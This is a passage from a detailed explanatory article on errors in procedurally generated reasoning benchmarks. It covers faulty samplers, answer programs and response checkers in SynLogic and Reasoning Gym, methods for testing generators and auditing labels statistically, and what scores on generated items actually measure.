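Sileo and colleagues have a conflict of interest because they built a competing library. They corrected their own generators throughout development but examined the other two libraries only afterwards. They acknowledge that the audit was neither independent nor blinded, and say that it doesn't rank the libraries by quality. However, they name each faulty generator and the exact version of the code, so anyone can check the findings. The maintainers of the two libraries don't appear to have replied publicly,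 and it is unclear whether they have fixed the bugs.

### Samplers that produce impossible puzzles

SynLogic's Futoshiki generator fills in a valid grid, then draws each inequality sign at random, regardless of the numbers on either side. Like the Futoshiki rejection sampler described earlier, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four default signs right, but it also keeps the puzzles that fail. About 94% of the stored solutions therefore break the puzzle's rules.

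In another SynLogic puzzle, the solver places stars on a grid so that no two touch, even diagonally. For the default 4 × 4 grid, the code contains a fixed solution in which the stars in the last two rows touch at a corner. Only two of the 24 ways to put one star in each row and column of this grid keep all the stars apart. The library has a function that checks placements, but the code skips it for this size.

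A Reasoning Gym geometry task gives all but one of the angles of a convex polygon and asks for the last one. The generator checks only that the missing angle is positive. If three angles of a four-sided shape are 40°, 50° and 60°, subtraction correctly gives 210° for the fourth, but no such convex polygon exists because none of its angles can exceed 180°.

### Answer programs with the wrong rules

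Reasoning Gym's syllogism task asks whether a conclusion follows from two premises. Its answer program would accept this argument:

- All cats are animals.
- All dogs are animals.
- Therefore, all cats are dogs.

In traditional logic, a statement distributes a term if it makes a claim about every member of the group the term names. "All cats are animals" distributes "cats" but not "animals". In a valid syllogism, every term distributed in the conclusion must also be distributed in a premise, and at least one premise must distribute the middle term, which links the premises. The program checks only the first condition. "Cats" meets it, but neither premise distributes the middle term, "animals", so the argument is invalid and the label is wrong.

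The answer program for SynLogic's arithmetic task evaluates repeated powers in the wrong order. By convention, `2 ** 3 ** 2` means 2 to the power of 3², which is 512, but the program works from left to right and gets 8² = 64.

An answer program can also apply a correct rule but stop too early. SynLogic's Minesweeper task asks for every hidden cell that must contain a mine. Suppose one cell shows 1 and has two hidden neighbors, A and B. The cell next to it shows 2 and has three hidden neighbors, A, B and C. Exactly one of A and B contains a mine, so C must contain the second mine. The program misses this because it marks mines only where the number of mines left to find equals the number of hidden neighbors. A model that finds every mine can therefore give a longer and more accurate answer than the label.

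### Questions that don't match the code

Reasoning Gym's power task prints negative numbers without parentheses. If the base is −2 and the exponent is 2, the program computes (−2)² = 4, but the question shows −2², which normally means −4. The missing parentheses don't matter when the exponent is odd, since −2³ is −8 either way. The question also asks for scientific notation, but the label is an ordinary decimal.

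In a calendar task from the same library, the program counts the business days between two dates. The second date can fall in the following year, but the template prints the starting year for both. A period from December 21, 2026 to January 8, 2027 would appear in the question as ending on January 8, 2026, before it began.

SynLogic has a similar problem outside its default settings. In a puzzle about liars, the code should negate "at least one person tells the truth" as "everyone lies", but the template prints "at least one person lies". That is not a negation, because both statements are true when one person is honest and another lies. Sileo and colleagues left this fault out of their total because the default version of the puzzle appears correct.

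### Checkers that accept wrong answers

One Reasoning Gym task uses the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules. The correct answer is either "True" or "False". The response checker converts both the response and the label with Python's `bool` function before comparing them. But Python treats any non-empty text as true, so `bool("False")` is `True`. The checker therefore gives full credit to any non-empty response, including wrong answers and unrelated words.

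The integration task has a less obvious fault. Its checker differentiates the response and compares the result with the function in the question, which is normally a sound test. In one default version, however, the code creates sin and cos as unknown functions, not as the sine and cosine functions. SymPy may then leave an integral such as ∫ x sin(x) dx unevaluated, and the generator stores that expression as the label. Differentiating it returns x sin(x), so the label passes the check even though the program hasn't integrated anything.

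The audit confirmed 12 other faults.

| Library | Task | Part at fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynLogic | Number cages | Answer program | Drops remainders in division, and can add a leftover cell to a group without updating the group's target |
| SynLogic | Object properties | Template | Asks about properties of replacement objects that the text never gives |
| SynLogic | Meeting times | Answer program | Blocks the last hour of the day for someone one time zone ahead, instead of shifting that person's schedule |
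| SynLogic | True-or-false expressions | Answer program | Counts "the Great Wall of China is visible from space" as true |
| SynLogic | Mistakes in sorting words | Template | Puts a deliberate misreading from the worked solution into the question's word list as well |
| Reasoning Gym | Mahjong | Sampler | Picks the outcome first and doesn't fully check that the cards produce it |
| Reasoning Gym | Go | Sampler and response checker | Adds a stone that may spoil the planted capture, then accepts only that move |
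| Reasoning Gym | Family relationships | Answer program | Reverses some relationships, such as "mother-in-law" for "daughter-in-law" |
| Reasoning Gym | Time intervals | Answer program | Ignores the printed times and time zones in one date format |
| Reasoning Gym | Counting siblings | Template | Describes a woman's siblings, then asks about the brother of an unconnected man |
| Reasoning Gym | Counting rectangles | Answer program | Misses rectangles formed where others overlap |
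| Reasoning Gym | Moving boxes | Response checker | Skips invalid moves, and ignores the required efficiency and conflicts between simultaneous moves |

### Several valid answers, one stored

Ten SynLogic generators and six Reasoning Gym generators store one solution without establishing that it is the only one. Sileo and colleagues list these cases separately from the faults, because a response checker could accept any solution that meets the conditions. For SynLogic, they treat the lack of a uniqueness guarantee as a problem mainly when a model is trained to reproduce the stored solution.

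In Reasoning Gym, the checkers for six tasks reject alternative answers that also fit the problem. In one task, the model must find an input that makes a program produce a given output, but the checker never runs the program on the model's input. If the program squares a number and the required output is 9, both 3 and −3 work, but a checker with 3 as its stored answer will reject −3. In another task, the model must decode a message without being told how far the cipher has shifted each letter. Every possible shift gives a decoded text, and only the assumption that the message is in English singles one out.

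A model that gives a valid alternative answer loses credit, just as it would if the label were wrong. Adding these six generators to the 13 with confirmed faults gives 19 out of 105, or 18%.

### The river-crossing dispute

A faulty sampler was also central to a public argument about whether AI models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses to zero once puzzles pass a certain size. The team, at Apple, generated four types of puzzle and used simulators to check each move.

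In one of the four puzzles, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The team made the puzzle harder by adding pairs. The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that a three-person boat can't carry six or more pairs across under these rules. With a boat for four or more, the puzzle always has a solution. With a smaller boat, it has one only if

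N ≤ 2k − 1,

which allows three pairs for k = 2 and five for k = 3. The simulator correctly rejected every plan for six or more pairs, but no model could have passed. A short search would have revealed the problem. With six pairs, there are only 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of positions for the 12 people and the boat.

Lawsen wrote that the models received zeros for recognizing that these river-crossing puzzles were unsolvable. The comment doesn't include any responses to the puzzles to support this, so the models may have proposed invalid plans instead.

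In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They argued that their main finding still held because most failures began at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Models made their first invalid move as early as the fourth crossing.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tested another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on solvable versions only, with ten attempts at each. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, but a boat that size makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats, with every actor always next to their own agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings but almost no planning.

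Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where there is much less room for error. It had little trouble with the two-person boat, so the failures at three pairs in the Apple study may be specific to the models tested. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, since five pairs in a small boat were harder than 100 in a larger one.

Lawsen also criticized the Tower of Hanoi results, arguing that models cut their answers short because the list of moves becomes so long. Every Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a solution, so this objection concerns only the response format. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, Gemini still began to struggle at around eight disks. The impossible river crossings invalidate part of the original evidence but don't explain all the failures.

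### Scattered and systematic errors

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and the errors are scattered at random, a perfect model scores about 95% on every question type and difficulty level, so comparisons between tasks remain roughly fair. In the river-crossing puzzle, a perfect model would instead score 100% up to five pairs and 0% from six pairs on, which looks like a limit on its ability. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 responses per model for each puzzle, but collecting more would not have changed the zero scores.

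Generator bugs also make the overall error rate harder to predict. Suppose each label has a probability e of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the share of wrong labels among n items has a standard deviation of

√(e(1 − e)/n).

Now suppose the items come in equal numbers from G generators, and each generator has the same probability e of a bug that makes all its labels wrong. The standard deviation becomes

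√(e(1 − e)/G).

For 2,000 items and e = 5%, the share of wrong labels has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points if errors are scattered across items. If the items come from 20 generators and each error affects a whole generator, the standard deviation is about 4.9 points. In that case, there is a 36% chance that no generator is faulty and a 7.5% chance that at least three are, which would make at least 15% of the labels wrong.

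Bugs can also push scores in opposite directions. The Game of Life checker gives 100% to any model that writes something. A perfect Futoshiki solver would score about 6% if the checker accepted only the stored grid. On a benchmark split equally between these two tasks, that solver would average 53%, which looks ordinary but doesn't measure its ability at either task.

A model can learn a consistent error during training. The syllogism task rewards a model for accepting invalid arguments of one particular form, so the model may come to accept them elsewhere. A model can't learn such a pattern from scattered errors. A library with some faulty generators can still be useful for training. Stojanovski and colleagues report that training on Reasoning Gym tasks improved scores on outside benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, although this does not show that all the labels were correct.

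Other projects can inherit the bugs when they reuse the code. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* translates the templates of 94 tasks into 10 languages, with native speakers checking the wording. If all 94 are among the 105 that Sileo and colleagues audited, they include at least two of the 13 faulty generators. The project also adapted some of the code and may have fixed those bugs. But translating a template doesn't correct its answer program, so any bug left in that program can produce the same wrong label in every language.

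## Testing a generator before and after release

No single test covers every part of a generator. Checking the answer program doesn't reveal a faulty response checker, and a question can be unclear even when both parts are correct. The table lists six tests in the order a developer would usually run them.

| Test | Faults it can catch | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force on small instances | Wrong formulas or search methods, impossible puzzles, extra solutions | Faults that appear only in large instances |
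| A second implementation | Coding mistakes in instances of any size | A misreading that both programs share |
| Responses of known correctness | Response checkers that are too strict or too lenient | Wrong labels |
| Comparing labels with strong models' answers | Wrong labels, unclear questions | Mistakes that the models share with the label |
| Reading a random sample by hand | Frequent faults of any kind | Rare faults, and every fault in other generators |
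| Statistics on many models' results | Wrong labels in a released benchmark | Faults in items that every model passes or every model fails |

### Brute force on small instances

A brute-force program tries every possible answer. It is too slow for large problems, but it is short and hard to get wrong, so a developer can use it to check a faster program's answers on small problems.

Suppose a generator produces questions about the fewest time slots that a set of exams needs. Its answer program takes the exams in alphabetical order and puts each one in the first slot where it clashes with nothing. This method can give too many slots, even with only four exams. If art clashes with chemistry, chemistry with drama, and drama with biology, the program puts art and biology in slot 1, chemistry in slot 2, and drama in slot 3. Two slots are enough, with art and drama in one and biology and chemistry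 in the other.

Four exams form six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of clashes, and brute force can solve them all instantly. The faster program is wrong on three of these patterns. It is right on all eight patterns for three exams, so a developer who tested no more than three exams would release a faulty generator.

Whoever writes the brute-force program should work from the printed question. Someone who works from the answer program's code is likely to copy any misreading of the question, such as dropping remainders in a division puzzle.

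Exhaustive search also exposes samplers that produce impossible items, like the river crossings with six pairs. The problem can be common when a language model invents the tasks. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 websites for training AI agents and found that only 48.6% of the tasks on them were feasible. They then repaired the sites until they passed a set of checks, which included finding a sequence of actions that completed each task, and the share of feasible tasks rose to 94.8%.

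Brute force can't check instances large enough to cause timeouts or large rounding errors. Testing relationships that must hold at any size partly fills this gap. For example, renaming the exams can't change how many slots they need, and adding a clash can't reduce the number. The alphabetical program fails the renaming test because a different order can change its answer from three to two.

### A second implementation

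Two people who independently write programs for the same problem are unlikely to make the same coding mistake, so comparing their programs' outputs can reveal errors. Deveci and colleagues did this for ArgGYM, the benchmark of arguments under fixed rules. Its labels come from an argumentation engine called PyArg, and they recomputed the labels with Arg2P, an engine that another team had written. The two engines agreed on the status of every claim across 11,400 sets of premises and rules, including versions produced by the updates and reference solutions. A third program, written from the mathematical definitions, also agreed.

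The comparison found one difference. PyArg treats two rules with the same content but different names as one rule, while Arg2P keeps them separate. This changed the intermediate steps for 380 sets but none of the labels. It could still affect grading, because a model might add a duplicate rule in its answer. Deveci and colleagues therefore screened 17,640 saved answers, found 625 at risk and regraded those with Arg2P. Three verdicts changed, all from wrong to right, and no model's overall score moved by more than 0.1 percentage points.

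Rerunning all 1,440 items with PyArg itself produced no failures. That test can catch errors in saving and loading the items, but it can't catch PyArg's own mistakes, because the rerun would repeat them.

Both engines received the formal premises and rules, so their agreement can't reveal a mistake in the prompt that a model reads.

Agreement is also weak evidence if a developer has used one program to correct the other. *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop* (2026) compares a public checker for floor plans with the private program it imitates. The two programs agreed on 99.6% of the plans in the main test, but the developers had already corrected the checker wherever the two disagreed on those plans. The better evidence comes from 4,000 plans that the developers had never used for corrections. The programs agreed on 100.0% of the 3,998 that both could process.

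### Responses of known correctness

As in the fuzzing study described earlier, a developer can test the response checker with responses whose correctness is already certain. For the exam timetable, a small set might look like this:

| Response | Correct verdict | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's own timetable | Accept | The checker can't read the required format, or rejects everything |
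| The same timetable with the slots renumbered | Accept | The checker accepts only the stored answer |
| An empty response | Reject | The checker treats a missing answer as a pass |
| A timetable without the art exam | Reject | The checker doesn't require every exam |
| A timetable with one exam moved to a clashing slot | Reject | The checker misses some clashes |
| A timetable that lists art in two slots | Reject | The checker ignores additions |

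Testing a checker with only an empty response can fail to show that it is too lenient. The Game of Life checker in Reasoning Gym would reject an empty response but accepts all other wrong answers.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, turned this kind of test into a formal procedure. Veritas is a system that writes checkers for tasks done by AI agents. To measure its accuracy, the team needed verdicts they could trust, so they first tested the official checkers of existing benchmarks. The full procedure has five requirements:

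1. The checker accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some of the test responses and rejects others.
3. If someone deletes one of its conditions, the verdict on at least one test response changes.
4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the response or the checker is at fault.
5. Three runs give the same verdicts.

The third requirement is a test of the test responses. If deleting a condition changes nothing, none of the responses was testing that condition.

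On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, 89 of the 146 tasks had checkers that graded every test response correctly. On another 33, the checker rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one near miss, such as a solution with one step removed. These checkers caught 53% of a task's near misses on average. On 23 of the remaining 24 tasks, an agent that did nothing earned full marks.

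A changed solution isn't always wrong, so a person has to examine the ones that unexpectedly pass. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the reference solution still earned full marks on 50 of 106 tasks after one line was deleted. But on at least 18 of those 50, the line was only a comment or documentation. The team therefore reported a stricter count of 36 tasks, on which the solution still earned full marks after they removed a whole block of changes.

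These benchmarks consist of fixed tasks, so the figures aren't error rates for generators. Generators are easier to test this way because a few lines of code can produce all the test responses for every new instance. But Zhang and colleagues point out that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient, since they cover only the responses that someone thought to build.

Verifiers can overlook unrequested additions to a correct solution. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, edited correct solutions to tasks in simulated apps and business software. Both benchmarks' checkers rejected every edit that made the result incomplete or incorrect, but they accepted some edits that made unrequested changes. In one AppWorld task, an agent must send payment requests to three coworkers. The original tests still pass if the agent sends a duplicate request,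 because they match each request to a coworker without counting the requests. Adding a count fixed this without rejecting any of the correct solutions tested. In WorkArena, a checker called once after the form was submitted accepted all 36 valid runs that had filled in an extra field. Abrich read the checkers' code before choosing the edits, so these results show that the gaps exist but don't measure how often agents make such changes.

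Obvious mistakes make a checker look better than it is. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a first round of tests in which the checkers rejected all the conspicuous errors. A harder round included numbers just inside and just outside the permitted tolerance, at 0.99 and 1.01 times the limit. It also used the correct output for a different instance, and outputs computed with one of the inputs ignored. The checkers gave the wrong verdict in 9 of 1,200 cases. A developer can apply both ideas to a generator by submitting one item's label as the answer to another item, or by computing an answer with one slot left at its old value. (If the two items happen to have the same answer, the checker should of course accept it.)

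None of these responses would expose a wrong label. If the answer program is wrong, the "correct" test response contains the same mistake, and the checker accepts it.

### Disagreement with strong models

As in the audits described earlier, strong models can answer a sample of items, and a person can then examine the items where the models disagree with the label. The models' answers should never replace labels automatically. On the cybersecurity benchmarks, automatic replacement would have made nearly three correct labels wrong for every wrong label it fixed.

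Easy instances are the best place to start looking for wrong labels, because a model makes few mistakes on them. Suppose 1% of a generator's labels are wrong and a model gets 98% of the other items right. Among 1,000 items, the model's answer differs from the label about 30 times, 10 because of wrong labels and 20 because of the model's mistakes, so a reviewer who checks these cases finds a bad label in about one out of three. On harder instances, where the model gets only half the items right, there are 495 mistakes for the same 10 bad labels, and the reviewer has to read about 50 cases to find one.

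Sorting the disagreements by generator also helps. Ten disagreements spread across ten generators may be ordinary model mistakes, but ten from one generator suggest a bug, which the reviewer may find after reading only two or three of them. A task on which every strong model scores zero is worth checking even if it is supposed to be hard.

After reproducing a fault in their library, Sileo and colleagues reduced it to a minimal example and added a regression test, which reruns the example after later changes to check that the fault hasn't returned.

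Comparing models' answers with the labels can't reveal a mistake that both contain. For example, if the code follows the one natural reading of a template, the models will agree with the label even if a careful reader could defend another answer.

### How many instances to read

A person should also read some items at random, including those that no test has flagged. If a share p of a generator's items are faulty, the chance that n random instances are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, the reviewer sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

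p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a reviewer reads 60 random instances and finds no errors, the generator's error rate is probably below about 5% (the 95% upper confidence limit is 4.9%). For n instances without an error, this limit is roughly 3/n. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 such instances, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

The limit applies only to the generator and settings that produced the sample. Sixty easy instances don't put a limit on the error rate of hard ones, or on that of a second generator, which may have a bug in every item. Reading 60 instances from each of Reasoning Gym's 105 generators would take 6,300 items.

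A reviewer who spreads 60 instances over a whole library can miss a faulty generator. If the library has 100 generators and the items are drawn at random from all of them, there is a 55% chance that the sample contains nothing from a given generator. Finding no errors in the sample suggests that the library's overall error rate is at most about 5%, but several generators could still be wrong every time.

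The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, the limit for 60 clean instances rises from 4.9% to 6.1%. If they find an error and the developer fixes it, the reviewers should draw a new sample, since the old one is no longer an independent test.

Reading randomly chosen instances is a poor way to find rare bugs. If a bug affects one draw in a hundred, a random sample of 60 will contain no affected instances 55% of the time. A better way is to set each slot to its smallest and largest values, to zero, or to the same value as another slot.

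### Statistics for released benchmarks

After release, developers can also use the results of many models to find bad items. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied the statistical method mentioned earlier, which flags items on which better models don't do better, to nine benchmarks. Experts found real flaws in up to 84% of the flagged items. The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so it can also flag a sound item that depends on another skill. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) adds that grading errors in AI benchmarks may follow a pattern, which makes the assumptions behind many such statistics less plausible. Errors caused by generator bugs clearly follow a pattern.

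Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed a more elaborate version. Item response theory describes each item by a curve, and Land and Bikel use one with four parameters:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

P is the probability that a model's answer matches the label, and θ is the model's ability. The item's difficulty, b, sets where on the ability scale P changes fastest, and a sets how sharply it changes there. The floor, c, is the probability for very weak models, often near 25% on a four-option question. The ceiling, d, is the probability for a model of unlimited ability.

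For a hard item with a correct label, the curve stays low for most models but eventually climbs towards 1. If the label is wrong, strong models move away from it, and the curve falls towards 0. The method therefore fits the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compares the fits:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

Here ℓ is the average log probability that the fitted curve assigns to the models' actual results. A positive Δℓ means the falling curve fits better, so the label may be wrong.

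Suppose the weaker half of the models match the label and the stronger half don't. A falling curve might give each of these results a probability of 90%. A rising curve fits these results best when it stays flat at 50%. Δℓ is then ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, or about 0.59, which puts the item near the top of the review list.

Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They estimated the models' abilities from the items that fit the general ranking, then fitted each item separately. Among the 200 items with the highest Δℓ, 95% had wrong labels, not counting items with more than one acceptable answer. Among all 874 items with a positive Δℓ, 81% had a wrong label or more than one acceptable answer.

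Simply ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the label worked nearly as well, with 91.5% of the top 200 mislabeled. The full method also needs many models. With 29 models, 90% of its top 100 items were mislabeled, but with seven only 71% were, slightly worse than simple counting.

These percentages depend on GPT-5.4's judgments of which labels were correct. People couldn't recheck 20,000 items, so GPT-5.4 assessed other models' arguments for and against each label. If strong models make the same mistake, their answers will contradict a correct label, and GPT-5.4 may wrongly judge the label to be bad. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out a bias shared by the other models. Land and Bikel read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a label when both answers were acceptable.

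A tempting wrong answer can produce the same falling curve as a wrong label. The method flagged six GPQA Diamond science questions on which weak models seemed to guess at random while stronger ones chose the same plausible alternative. Land and Bikel had assumed that all GPQA labels were correct, and the response data can't show whether these six are.

Among the flagged items, the most common source of bad labels was a mechanical rule that rewarded the wrong thing. RM-Bench, which tests whether models can recognize the better of two responses, deliberately pairs short good responses with long flawed ones. For one programming task, the "good" response had been shortened to a sentence restating the task, while the "flawed" one contained a working program. In another case, a function passed its automatic tests despite returning only one of the two numbers requested. The choice of benchmarks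 affects this finding, since RM-Bench supplied about half of the items and two-thirds of those flagged.

The share of items flagged also depends on the type of rule. The method flagged 21% of the items in a set labeled by code that checks whether responses follow precise instructions, but under 1% of those in multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH.

These statistics come from comparing many models on the same item, so they don't work if a generated benchmark gives each model fresh items. The developer can give every model the same fixed set, or treat all items from one generator at one difficulty setting as a single item and compare average scores.

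Items that all models pass or all models fail have to be examined separately, because there is no curve to fit. Land and Bikel found 27 items on which every model in the main group was marked wrong. Of these, 22 had wrong labels and the other five had two acceptable answers. Items that every model passes are usually harmless, but a checker that accepts everything would produce the same result.

### What to publish

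Other people can reconstruct the items and repeat these tests only if the developer publishes the code for all four parts of the generator, the exact versions of any solvers, and the starting value and settings for each item. Deveci and colleagues record the starting values of all accepted items and fix the version of PyArg. Sileo and colleagues also publish their audit material and "behavior hashes", short codes for detecting changes in what a generator does. If some items must stay secret, the developer can publish the code and a separate set of public items.

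Developers should list rejection rates by cause. The apples generator should accept about half of its draws, so an acceptance rate of 5% would point to a bug even if every accepted item looked fine. Developers should count timeouts and rejections by a screening model, like the judge in *VeRA*, as separate categories because both can remove sound but difficult items.

If a developer saves the models' responses and someone later finds a bug in the response checker, the developer can fix the checker and regrade those responses without paying to run the models again. Fixing a bug in the template costs more because the models have to answer the corrected question.

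Finally, the developer should keep a public list of known defects, with the generators, settings and versions affected. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an audit of CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs with formal proofs, that flagged 80 reference solutions and found four tasks impossible to complete. The auditors sent all their findings to CLEVER's developers, who accepted them and are correcting the next release. Until it comes out, anyone using the current version needs the list to know which items to leave out. After that, anyone reporting a score must give the version number, because the same model may score differently on the corrected benchmark.

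## What a score on generated items measures

If a model scores 80% on a generated benchmark with no faulty labels, it solved 80% of those items. Researchers usually want to conclude something broader, such as that the model reasons well or is better than a rival. Correct labels aren't enough to support that conclusion, which also depends on factors such as how many templates the items came from and whether the model trained on items from the same generator.

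### A thousand items from ten templates

Items from one template resemble each other, so a model that solves one will probably solve the next. Suppose a benchmark has 10 templates with 100 items each, and a model gets 80% of the 1,000 items right. If the items were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points.

Now suppose that results on two items from the same template have a correlation, ρ, of 0.3. If the model gets one item right, it has an 86% chance of getting another from that template right, compared with 56% if it gets the first one wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this situation, which adds the covariance of every pair of items in the same group to the usual variance. If every group has m items and the same correlation, the formula multiplies the variance by

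1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. Here it is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 1,000 items carry as much information as about 33 independent ones. The standard error rises to 7.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 94%.

| Templates | Items per template | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | Standard error at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 30.7 | 33 | 7.0 points |
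| 10 | 1,000 | 300.7 | 33 | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7 | 270 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

Drawing ten times as many items from the same templates barely improves the precision of the score, because the equivalent number of independent items cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, the correlation between results on items from the same template.

A correlation of 0.3 between items in the same group is realistic. Miller found that the clustered standard error on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each, was 1.88 times the ordinary one. With ten items per group, that implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, the ratio was 3.05.

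The larger standard error is the right one for a claim about problems of this general kind. If a researcher cares only about these ten templates, the choice of templates adds no uncertainty, and the standard error is about 1.1 points. Even the larger error is correct only if the templates are a random sample of the subject, but authors choose problems they know how to program.

A comparison of two models is more precise if both answer the same items, because a template that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If each score has a standard error of 7 points, the standard error of their difference is 9.9 points when the errors are uncorrelated, but 7.0 when their correlation is 0.5. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, researchers still largely report scores without error bars. Scores on the new AIME items in *VeRA* need the same care,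 since all 60 items for each year come from 30 seeds.

### Clues left by the sampler

A model can also get items right without solving them. Always giving the most common answer sometimes works, as with the apples problems and the unbalanced sets of logic formulas. That shortcut is easy to find by counting the labels, but others are harder to notice.

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies simple logic problems made of facts and rules. A problem might state that Alice is kind and that anyone kind is happy, then ask whether Alice is happy. A program finds the answer by applying the rules until nothing new follows.

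The team used BERT, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards. They first set its weights by hand so that it solved every problem in the set, which proved that it was large enough for the task. They then trained copies in the usual way on items from two samplers. The "rules-first" sampler draws facts and rules at random and then computes the label. The "labels-first" sampler decides which statements are true and then draws facts and rules to match. Either sampler can produce any problem in the set. The table gives accuracy by the number of reasoning steps a problem needs.

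| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

The correct method is the same for both samplers, so a model that had learned it would not have failed when the sampler changed. Training on a mixture of the two didn't solve the problem either. On six-step problems, accuracy was 95.6% for the mixture but 55.2% for a slightly altered version of the labels-first sampler, where random guessing would get 50%.

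One clue to the answer was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so the answer is more often "true" in problems with more rules. In the rules-first data, the label was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Because this follows from the logic, most samplers will produce the same clue unless they are deliberately designed to remove it.

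Removing a clue means discarding items until the labels balance. If a share p of a group has the more common label, only 2(1 − p) of the group survives, so the sampler must draw 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many items. Among problems with 15 facts, about 91% were true, so the sampler must draw about 5.5 times as many. Fixing the average rule length as well raised the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20, and also fixing the number of rules raised them to 99.1% and about 56. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such clues together is computationally infeasible. But balancing only the number of rules, for problems with up to 80 of them, raised the rules-first copy's accuracy on the other sampler's six-step problems from 57.3% to 68.1%.

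Results from a small model trained on one kind of puzzle are weak evidence about which clues current models use. But newer models do take shortcuts, such as listing each example's category instead of finding the rule the task asks for. Developers can easily check for clues by measuring how well a simple formula predicts the label from features such as the question's length. They can also draw some test items from a second sampler, which would have exposed BERT's failure immediately.

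### What a difficulty setting means

A higher difficulty setting makes a generator produce larger or more complicated problems, but it doesn't measure how much harder they are for a model. In 2025, Stojanovski and colleagues compared easy and hard settings in Reasoning Gym. The table shows how many percentage points two leading reasoning models of that time lost from the easy settings to the hard ones.

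| Category | o3-mini (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 71.9 | 61.8 |
| Graphs | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| Geometry | 33.1 | 11.8 |
| Algorithms | 25.6 | 27.9 |

The same change in the geometry settings lowered o3-mini's score by almost three times as many points as DeepSeek-R1's, so how difficult "hard" items are depends on the model.

Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that scores drop from easy to hard settings because models may be recognizing familiar solution patterns instead of reasoning robustly. A simpler possible explanation is that longer problems give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves about 90% of ten-step problems and 37% of hundred-step problems, even if it uses a sound method throughout. The drop alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

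Newer models also do worse at higher settings. On ArgGYM, the benchmark of arguments under fixed rules, Deveci and colleagues compared the first five of 15 levels with the last five. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.1% to 76.5%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 57.5% to 35.0%, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 45.2% to 16.0%. The team describes the levels as increasingly rich in structure but not as a calibrated scale of difficulty. After they controlled for measurable properties of the problems, the level had no detectable effect in 11 of the 12 tasks.

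The scoring rule also affects how steep a drop looks. When Qwen3.5-27B had to give the status of several claims, its partial-credit score fell from 95.1 to 84.5 out of 100 between the early and late levels. The share of completely correct answers, calculated from the same responses, fell from 72.5% to 10.0%.

Developers can calibrate a difficulty scale by measuring the success rate of many models or people at each setting. They would have to repeat the measurement as models change, because different settings may be hard for a new model.

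### Training on the generator

Fresh items prevent a model from repeating memorized answers, but anyone with the code can train a model on the generator. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on new ArgGYM items from 82 combinations of task and level, none above level 12, and used the response checkers to issue rewards. The model's success rate on 1,440 unseen items rose from 20.4% to 53.3%.

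The trained model scored 52.7% on the published benchmark. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the same family nearly seven times its size, scored 39.3% without this training.

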